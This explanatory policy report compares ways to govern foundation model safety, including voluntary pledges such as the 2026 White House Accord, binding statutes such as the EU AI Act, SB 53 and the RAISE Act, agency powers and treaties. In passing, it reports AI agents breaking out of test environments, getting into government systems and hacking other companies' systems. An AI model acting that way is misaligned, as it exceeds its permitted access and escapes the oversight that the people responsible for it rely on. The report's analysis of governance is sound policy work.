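# Policy instruments for foundation model safety: voluntary or binding rules, agency powers, and national or international action

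## What governments are choosing between

Governments use policy instruments for foundation model safety to try to get AI developers to find and manage severe risks from their most capable models. These risks include help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and AI systems escaping human control. A policy instrument is anything a government uses to change conduct, such as a pledge, a statute, an agency order or a treaty. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), records continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, so governments are choosing instruments before these questions are settled.

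### Foundation models and frontier models

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data such as text, images and computer code, that many products can use. The same model may power a chatbot, a programming tool and a bank's customer service, so a flaw in it can affect all of them. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time, and a model that was at the frontier last year may be ordinary now.

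Lawyers need a more precise definition than "among the most capable". They usually use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need almost four months of continuous work to reach that threshold. Some bills also consider the developer's size. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 used the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

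Compute appeals to legislators because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts. But it measures how much computation went into training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, a figure cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). At the chip speed above, that is about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A month later, DeepSeek's R1 showed how much reasoning ability a developer could add after the main training run.

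### Why a developer might spend too little on safety

When a foundation model causes an accident, people other than its developer bear part of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could remove a 1 per cent chance of a $5 billion accident by spending $10 million on tests. The tests are worth $50 million to society (1 per cent of $5 billion). If the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, they are worth $5 million to the developer, which therefore saves money by skipping them. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for more of the damage, but never more than the company is worth, and the accidents that worry governments most would do more damage than that.

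Outsiders also cannot see the risk because, as Schiff (2026) points out in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, firms hold the key information about their own data, designs and working practices. A customer who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one has no reason to pay extra for care. A small number of companies have mostly made release decisions through what Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, call an "internal, largely private weighing". Two years later, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the companies used different safety thresholds and each judged for itself whether its models met them.

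Competition can also discourage companies from testing their models voluntarily. A company that holds a model back for three months of testing loses customers to a rival that does not. Both might prefer that both test, but neither can bring that about alone. A report by the research organisation RAND on security at AI developers cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation is enough. A common rule removes the disadvantage of being careful if it covers the rival too.

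None of this proves that a given rule would do more good than harm. RAND also warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation, shut out small firms and weaken American competitiveness. Companies' own judgements about risk also did not obviously go wrong in the early years. Bateman and colleagues found no compelling evidence, as of July 2024, that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should have kept back. Their finding, which they called tentative, covered only models whose weights (the numerical parameters that drive a model's behaviour) anyone can download. By November 2026, however, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee could cite AI agents that had broken out of test environments and got into government systems, in their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

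### Legal force, who applies the rule, and level

A government can decide separately how much legal force an AI rule has, who applies it, and what level of government sets it, but debates about AI policy often treat these as a single decision.

Policy instruments range in legal force from voluntary commitments to binding rules. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state that does not itself create a legal duty. One example is the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six AI firms made promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Breaching a binding rule has a legal consequence, such as a fine or an order. A code of practice falls between the two. It is a detailed text that developers may follow to show that they comply with a more general legal duty. A legislature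 can encourage developers to follow a code by adding a safe harbour, which is legal protection for companies that follow a specified standard. It might, for instance, give them a defence if someone later sued.

A policy's legal form does not always show how enforceable it is. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that voluntary guidance may explain a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry no penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but it has no penalties for private companies and relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure.

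The simplest option is for the company to apply the rule itself. *The Elite Eight*, a set of proposals from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reports that most leading developers have a safety framework, a written plan for finding and managing severe risks from their models, although the plans differ in detail and approach. In an independent audit, a body outside the company does the checking. California has passed a law on such bodies, SB 813, and in November 2026 its governor published recommendations that would make outside testing compulsory, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

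A public agency can apply the rule instead, within its remit, meaning the subjects and powers that a statute or executive order assigns to it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, already applies its general powers to companies' claims about AI, including claims about safety, according to a May 2026 article in the National Law Review. It can therefore act against a developer that misleads the public, but it would find it harder to act against one that describes a dangerous model honestly. Britain's AI Security Institute is an expert body that tests frontier models but lacks the powers of a regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees the institute neither access before release nor any action when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee wants a new, separate regulator. The remaining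 option is the courts, which can award damages or uphold an agency's order, but only once someone brings a case, usually after the harm has occurred.

The choice between state and federal regulation matters most where the two conflict. In the United States, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Floor preemption is a milder version that leaves stricter state rules in place. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from placing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline that changed this clause to floor preemption. At a December debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the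 states to keep matters such as fraud and children's safety. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted one national standard because he said conflicting rules burden small businesses most. It is unclear how soon Congress will act. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports low expectations of comprehensive federal measures within five to ten years, though the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 may change the likelihood.

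Governments need other tools to act internationally. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts another's tests or certificates as equal to its own, so a developer need not pass the same test twice. Export controls legally limit the sending of goods, software or technology to certain countries or persons. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. Any agreement between states also raises the question of verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping it. Some agreements have hardly any written text to check against. The US Treasury Secretary said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but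 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks mentions this.

| Instrument | Example | Legal force | Who applies it | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | White House Accord, 2026 | Promise | The companies and auditors they hire | Nation | Mascellino |
| Statute | EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding rule | A new AI Office, the European Commission and national authorities | Group of nations | Prabhakar and colleagues |
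| Code of practice | EU code for general-purpose AI models, 2025 | Voluntary text under a statute | The companies, with the AI Office judging compliance with the Act | Group of nations | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Agency power | FTC action on claims about AI | Binding rule from an older, general statute | Existing agency and courts | Nation | National Law Review |
| Independent audit | California's SB 813, 2026 | Statute that sets a framework for verifiers | Private verification bodies | State | Random Lengths News |
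| International agreement | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Promise between governments | Each government for itself | World | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| Export control | US rule on chips rented overseas, 2026 | Binding rule | Existing agency | Nation, with effects abroad | Lau and colleagues |

Few of these instruments work alone. The EU's binding Act relies partly on a voluntary code, because the Act states duties in general terms and the code explains how developers can meet them. Voluntary rules can also gain force without a new law. The National Law Review article describes how the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST has become a baseline in procurement and private contracts, where ignoring it has consequences. Internationally, states can sign a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration, though a treaty without verification may in practice achieve little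 more than a declaration. The British MPs concluded that five approaches may be necessary together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

### Five tests for comparing instruments

An instrument changes conduct only if it makes a developer do something that it would not have done anyway, so publishing a plan it had already written does not count. This is the hardest test to apply, since nobody observes what the company would have done without the rule. Comparing policies on paper does not settle the question. Prabhakar and colleagues score the written policies of eight jurisdictions, but they state that their scores do not estimate enforcement or results.

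To enforce a rule, someone must be able to detect breaches and make them cost more than they save. If inspectors catch one breach in ten and the fine is $10 million, the expected penalty is $1 million, so a company that saves $2 million by breaking the rule still gains $1 million on average.

Policy instruments differ in how easily their makers can revise them. Schiff describes the "pacing problem", in which technology moves so fast that policymakers can only try to catch up. In the EU, for example, officials who had worked on AI for years were largely caught by surprise when generative AI became popular in late 2022. Easy revision also has a drawback, because a company can weaken a voluntary commitment as quickly as it can strengthen it.

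Regulation burdens companies, which need staff and time to comply, the public, which waits longer for useful products, and governments, which pay regulators' salaries. Estimates of the costs can depend heavily on assumptions. The trade association that Schruers heads calculates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but it assumes that AI adoption would then be faster, and the resulting extra tax revenue makes up about $561 billion of the total.

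A rule may miss a developer because its model falls below the compute threshold, the company is based abroad, or users have already downloaded the weights. Most of the advanced models that concern the British MPs come from firms in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. An American rule also leaves a gap, because the leading Chinese systems were only three to eight months behind the best closed American ones in mid-2026, according to independent assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite.

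### From the 2023 commitments to December 2026

- July 2023: seven US companies promise the White House that they will test their models before release.
- November 2023: governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England sign a declaration on frontier AI risk.
- May 2024: developers make further voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes his predecessor's executive order on AI safety.
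- February 2025: the United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.
- July 2025: the US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- August 2025: the EU's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- December 2025: Executive Order 14365 directs the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- September 2026: the United States and China agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports, and six companies sign the White House Accord.
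- 18 November 2026: British MPs call for an AI safety bill on the same day that California's governor publishes his recommendations.
- 30 November 2026: the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20 countries, in a speech summarised in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.
- 3 December 2026: the Accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
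- 4 December 2026: King Charles III launches a set of industry-backed principles that, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), nobody designed to shape regulation.

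## The case for voluntary commitments

A president can get voluntary commitments from AI companies within weeks, without a vote in the legislature. Supporters argue that this is useful while the technology is changing fast and nobody is sure which safety measures work, because it puts some measures in place early and helps legislators learn what to require later. They can hold this view and still think binding law will eventually be better.

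### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 21 July those four companies, with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, signed voluntary commitments, and eight more companies joined in September. The companies promised to share information, let outsiders test their systems before release, and develop watermarks to identify AI-generated content (Michigan Public, 2023). Some of the outside testing took place in August at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. The reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the commitments left open who would audit the companies or hold them to account. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence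 Companies* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, records that the White House announced the commitments together with a planned executive order and an intention to seek bipartisan legislation, rather than as a substitute for law.

Sixteen companies went further in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. These promises were specific enough for outsiders to check whether the companies kept them.

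### Why start with promises

Companies signed the 2023 commitments less than three months after the first White House meeting. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began more than four years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. A slow legislature may also work from an outdated picture of the technology. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that in September 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said the proposals that a House task force on AI had published less than two years earlier had been "rendered obsolete".

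Supporters also argue that the companies know things that a regulator does not. President Trump told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". According to an article on the White House Accord in the National Law Review, developers have technical knowledge that officials may lack, so a rule that prescribes every safeguard could soon be out of date. For example, a law might specify a test of hacking skill that every new model passes easily a year later, while a company that has promised to test for hacking can switch to a harder test.

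This is a good argument for leaving the details to the companies, which a binding law can also do. The same article suggests that Congress could require effective controls and independent testing without prescribing technical methods. A legislature would still have to know enough to describe the general duty and judge whether a company had met it. The argument that companies know more therefore favours voluntary commitments most clearly in the early years, when officials cannot yet do either.

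A company can revise a voluntary commitment by publishing a new version, which makes mistakes easier to correct. This is valuable when experts disagree about which tests predict danger.

Voluntary commitments can also cover companies that no single legislature could easily regulate. The Seoul signatories included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Governments that disagree about regulation can still endorse this approach. According to MeriTalk, the declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the 2023 Bletchley Declaration put more emphasis on safety. But voluntary commitments cover only companies that choose to make them, and DeepSeek was not among the sixteen Seoul signatories.

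Legislators can then learn from what the companies try. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes an old problem in governing technology, which is that nobody can predict a technology's effects until people use it widely, and by then it may be too late to change course. Voluntary measures partly solve this, since companies can try audits and safety frameworks while the technology is young, and legislators can copy the ones that find problems. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) counts the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a safety framework. Some states have already begun this copying. Crowell & Moring's client note *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes state laws that require transparency plans and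 incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits.

### The White House Accord

The most important current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six technology executives, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

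The one-page Accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits", and its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. The Accord initially had no deadlines. Officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX attending in xAI's place, and they agreed on dates, which are listed in a Reuters report in The Standard.

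| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and use, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into systems | Announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
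| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

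The wording is weak in places. The newsletter AI Central counted 308 words and complained that the document uses "should" throughout. Telling a company that it "should" hire an auditor is advice, so a lawyer would find it hard to argue that the company broke its word by not hiring one. The closing lines are firmer. In them, the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. The December dates made the Accord more definite still, except for the board committee, which the companies only "aim" to convene.

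Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody is assigned to supervise compliance and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The National Law Review article also notes that the signatories did not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent of the company that pays it, what it must test, or whether anyone will publish the results. The last omission weakens the argument about learning before legislating, because legislators cannot tell whether audits found anything if companies keep the reports private.

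The signatories said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Supporters of the Accord disagree about its purpose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as settled. The disagreement matters because a company has less reason to accept a burdensome promise if it believes that no law will follow.

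### The threat of a law

Environmental economists worked out this connection when they studied companies that agreed to cut pollution further than the law required. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli published the best-known model in 1998. In its simplest form, a firm can accept a voluntary agreement that costs it V, or it can refuse and take its chances with the legislature. If it refuses, the legislature imposes a mandate with probability p, and the mandate would cost the firm M. Refusing therefore costs p × M on average, so the firm accepts the agreement if

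V ≤ p × M.

Suppose a mandate would cost an AI developer $100 million. If the developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a mandate, it will accept a voluntary commitment that costs up to $30 million. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, it will accept one that costs up to $10 million. The most a government can get through a voluntary commitment has then fallen by two thirds, even though the danger from the developer's models has not changed.

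These figures are upper limits, and a government that bargains badly will get less. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could leave the environment better or worse off, depending partly on the strength of the threat and on which side had more bargaining power. Letting the developer choose its own methods can help. If that cut the cost of reaching the same level of safety from $100 million to $60 million, a promise could replace the law without any loss of safety. But the developer would agree only if it put the chance of a mandate at 60 per cent or more.

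The formula also holds only if signing removes the threat entirely. If signing only reduces the chance of a mandate from 30 to 20 per cent, it saves the developer $10 million on average, and the developer will pay no more than that. The threat also has to last, because a company that signed to avoid a law has less reason to keep spending once the law becomes unlikely.

The history of American commitments is broadly consistent with the model. In 2023 the Biden administration asked for promises while preparing an executive order and seeking legislation. Duball reports that in September 2026 Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. The companies signed a one-page document that month with no dates or penalties. Voters then elected Democratic majorities in November, and in December the companies agreed to deadlines. This is weak evidence, since the officials may have planned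 to set dates all along, and state laws already in force gave the companies a separate reason to build up their controls.

According to AI Central, the companies that signed the Accord had spent September calling for binding federal oversight. That fits less well with the idea that companies make voluntary commitments to avoid a mandate. Perhaps some of them wanted one federal law in place of many state laws, or expected a mandate to hurt their rivals more than themselves. They may also have meant what they said about the danger. Companies can have commercial reasons for making commitments too. Huang said at the White House that safety "is how trust is earned", and a developer that sells to banks and hospitals might pay for an audit to win their trust.

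The model predicts free riding when there are several companies. Suppose each of six developers must spend $20 million to keep a promise, and the chance of a mandate rises by 5 percentage points if one quietly stops. The one that stops saves $20 million and adds only $5 million to its own expected costs. The other five each bear the same extra risk but save nothing. Threatening the whole industry with a mandate does not solve this problem, but penalizing the company that broke its promise might.

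### Promises with penalties

Han and colleagues studied such penalties in a mathematical model of a race between AI developers, in which two teams compete for a large prize. In each round, a team can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and work faster by a factor of s. A team that skips them risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

In the paper's main examples, s is 1.5, so careless teams finish 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, which multiplies their return by 1.5. Assume that the prize is 100 and that careless teams have a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out their return, and leave aside the small income that teams earn along the way. Two careful teams get 50 each, while two careless teams average 37.5 each. If a careless team races a careful one, the careless team takes the whole prize and averages 75, and the careful team gets nothing.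 Each team therefore does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both were careful than if both were careless.

This conflict arises only when the chance of disaster lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 33 to 78 per cent in this example. Above that range, carelessness is so dangerous that teams learn to avoid it. Below it, two careless teams do better than two careful ones, so a rule that punishes every careless team makes both worse off. A regulator would need to know the true risk to judge whether such a rule would help, and it usually doesn't know this early in a technology's development.

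Han and colleagues propose letting teams choose, before the race, whether to promise to be careful. The agreement stands only if both teams accept it. If a team then breaks its promise, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A team that refuses to promise can race as it likes. The paper simulated a population of 100 teams in which the more successful strategies spread by imitation. When the risk was low, teams that openly refused to promise became the most common, and no one punished them. In the lower part of the conflict range, the winning strategy was to promise, keep the promise and punish teams that broke theirs. At higher risks, most teams were careful even without an agreement. Letting teams choose therefore avoided needless punishment at low risk and still produced more safety where the teams' interests conflicted.

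The result depended on penalties. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams promised safety and then cheated. A weaker penalty from an outside institution also gave weaker results in the conflict range. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's public reputation might serve as a penalty. The Accord has no other penalty of its own, although the Federal Trade Commission might act against a signatory that misled the public about keeping it. The winning teams in the model also stopped being careful if their rival refused to promise, so refusing brought no advantage. The Accord's six signatories set no such condition, so a developer that stayed out can gain from their caution.

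The claim that carelessness is best when the risk is low is also questionable, because the model assumes that in a disaster the careless team loses its own gains and nobody else is harmed. If the model counted losses to people outside the company, caution would be the better choice at much lower levels of risk.

### Who writes the rules

Critics fear that the companies will use voluntary commitments to shape later laws in their favour. AI Central argues that the Accord's four layers describe safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight that the large developers already have. If Congress turned the layers into law, the signatories would comply from the first day, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to build everything from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the large developers' safety campaign as a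 way to lock out competitors through compliance costs. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were already unhappy about their lack of a voice in unpublished federal rules for frontier models, which the government had discussed with the largest companies at the White House.

If AI Central is right that the signatories already had all four layers, the Accord also changed very little. The December deadlines cast some doubt on that claim, because a company that already has an internal team and an external auditor does not need until the end of the month to get them. But the deadlines may just set dates for what the companies were doing anyway.

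Supporters reply that a voluntary commitment places no duty on anyone who has not signed it, so a start-up can ignore the Accord but would have to obey a statute. Han and colleagues add that heavy regulation can leave a few big firms in control of a market. Large developers also have the most experience with frontier models, so a government that kept them out of the drafting would lose the knowledge that makes voluntary commitments attractive.

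The reply is convincing as long as the commitments stay voluntary. It is weaker if supporters also want to base legislation on them, because start-ups could then face legal duties designed by their largest competitors. Congress could limit the harm by exempting developers below a compute or revenue threshold and by hearing from smaller companies before copying anything from the Accord. The signatories' regular meetings on standards are harder to defend, because rivals who agree on standards may also agree on the pace of development. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

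## The case for binding statutes

Developers that stayed out of the White House Accord can avoid the cost of its controls and audits while competing with the six companies that signed. A statute removes this advantage by placing the same duties on every developer above its threshold. Supporters of binding law also want penalties for companies that break the rules, and want elected legislators to decide how much risk the public should bear.

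### What a statute adds to a promise

Penalties can solve the free-riding problem that weakens voluntary commitments. If a regulator caught half of all breaches and fined each one $60 million, a developer that dropped a required $20 million safety programme would save $20 million but pay an average of $30 million in fines. Its rivals would face the same fine, so it would also have less reason to fear that they will drop their own programmes.

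This helps to explain why a developer might support a law that restricts it. Anthropic backed SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier models, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. A company that already pays for safety tests loses little when the law requires them, and it gains if its rivals have to start paying. This advantage also worries critics who think large developers want rules built around their own practices. A developer's support is therefore weak evidence of whether a law is good.

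An accident could harm people who never used the model and had no say in its release. Supporters of statutes argue that elected legislators should decide how much of this risk is acceptable, and many voters seem to want them to do more. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites a survey in which 65 per cent of Americans, and 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But legislators cannot determine from this survey which law to pass, and they can substantially weaken a bill before it takes effect. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. New York also cut the penalties in its RAISE Act tenfold, as Morrison Foerster describes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

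Statutes are also harder to undo than executive orders or voluntary commitments. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, but he would have needed Congress to repeal a statute. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment even more easily than a president can revoke an order.

The protection is incomplete, however, because several of these laws let developers write much of the content themselves. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. New leaders must still have a framework, but they can weaken its promises as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. To prevent this, a legislature has to set minimum standards for the framework or give a regulator the power to set them.

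### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

People harmed by an AI model may already be able to sue its developer, so advocates of new statutes need to explain why lawsuits are not enough. The economist Steven Shavell set out a standard way to compare lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The threat of damages gives a company a reason to be careful, while a safety rule tells it in advance what precautions to take. Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

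A simple formula shows why the company's ability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit matter so much for severe risks. Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of an accident by d, and the accident would cause harm H. The precaution is worth d × H to society. A company that fears only lawsuits can lose no more than its assets, A, and it loses them only if someone sues successfully, which happens with probability q. To the company, the precaution is therefore worth

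d × q × (the smaller of H and A).

If a precaution lowers the probability of a $100 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $100 million to society. But if the company has assets of $20 billion and victims would win half the time, the precaution is worth only $10 million to the company. A company that cares only about its own costs would refuse to spend $50 million on it, although society would gain twice that. A rule that requires the precaution can fix this, because a regulator can fine the company for skipping it long before an accident that could bankrupt the company.

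Victims of an AI accident may also struggle to win in court. They may not know which model an attacker used, and the developer can blame the attacker. New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else caused the harm, and it gives victims no right to sue under the law itself, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

Shavell's other two factors favour lawsuits. Developers usually know more than regulators about what their models can do, so a regulator may require the wrong precautions, whereas a company facing damages can choose the right ones. Disclosure duties reduce this disadvantage by giving officials some of the company's knowledge. The government may also know more than the developer about certain risks, such as those that depend on secret information about weapons. Lawsuits are also cheaper to run when accidents are rare, because courts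 act only after harm, while a regulator has to check careful companies too. The cost of these checks matters less here than in most industries, since few companies train frontier models.

The case for setting rules in advance is therefore strong for disasters whose damages would exceed a developer's assets, and much weaker for ordinary harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, where the victim can identify the developer and the developer can pay. Shavell thought societies should often combine regulation and liability. He also argued that following a regulation should not automatically protect a company from liability, because a company that knows its activity is unusually dangerous should still have a reason to do more than the rule requires.

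### What existing laws require

The EU, South Korea, China and at least three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have binding rules that cover foundation models. The table compares all of these except the Illinois law. New York's rules will take effect on 1 January 2027, and the others in the table already apply.

| Law | Scope | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
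|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models on the EU market | About 10^23, in official guidelines | Technical documents, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training data | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 10^25, as a presumption | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | "Without undue delay" | As for Article 53 |
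| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 10^26 | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York, with the same revenue tier | 10^26 | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
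| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI systems that affect Korean users or markets | 10^26, for the safety duties | Risk assessment, system for responding to incidents, labels on AI-generated content | None fixed | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Generative services for the public in mainland China | None | Content controls and, for services that could influence public opinion, a security assessment and filing | None fixed | Fines under other laws, suspension of the service |

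Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents that regulators can request, and to tell companies that build products on a model what it can and cannot do. A developer that releases its model under a free and open licence is exempt from both requirements unless the model poses systemic risk, but it must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

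Article 55 contains the safety duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V3 is close to this threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold that has comparable capabilities. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. The Act therefore requires results as well as paperwork, though it does not define how much reduction is enough.

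California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), relies more on disclosure. It succeeded SB 1047, a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework that covers "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These larger developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Legislators removed these summaries from the public disclosures, so the state receives them in confidence.

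New York's first version of the RAISE Act differed more from California's law than the current one does. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December 2025, and she signed those changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier text entirely and adopts California's revenue threshold. Two important differences remain: New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and its Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication. New York's law also applies only to models with some connection to New York, while California's is not explicitly limited to developers based in the state, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

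South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It covers far more than frontier models, including AI in medicine and hiring, but it places separate safety duties on systems above a compute threshold that the government sets by decree. Their developers must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A developer that neglects these duties faces a fine only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

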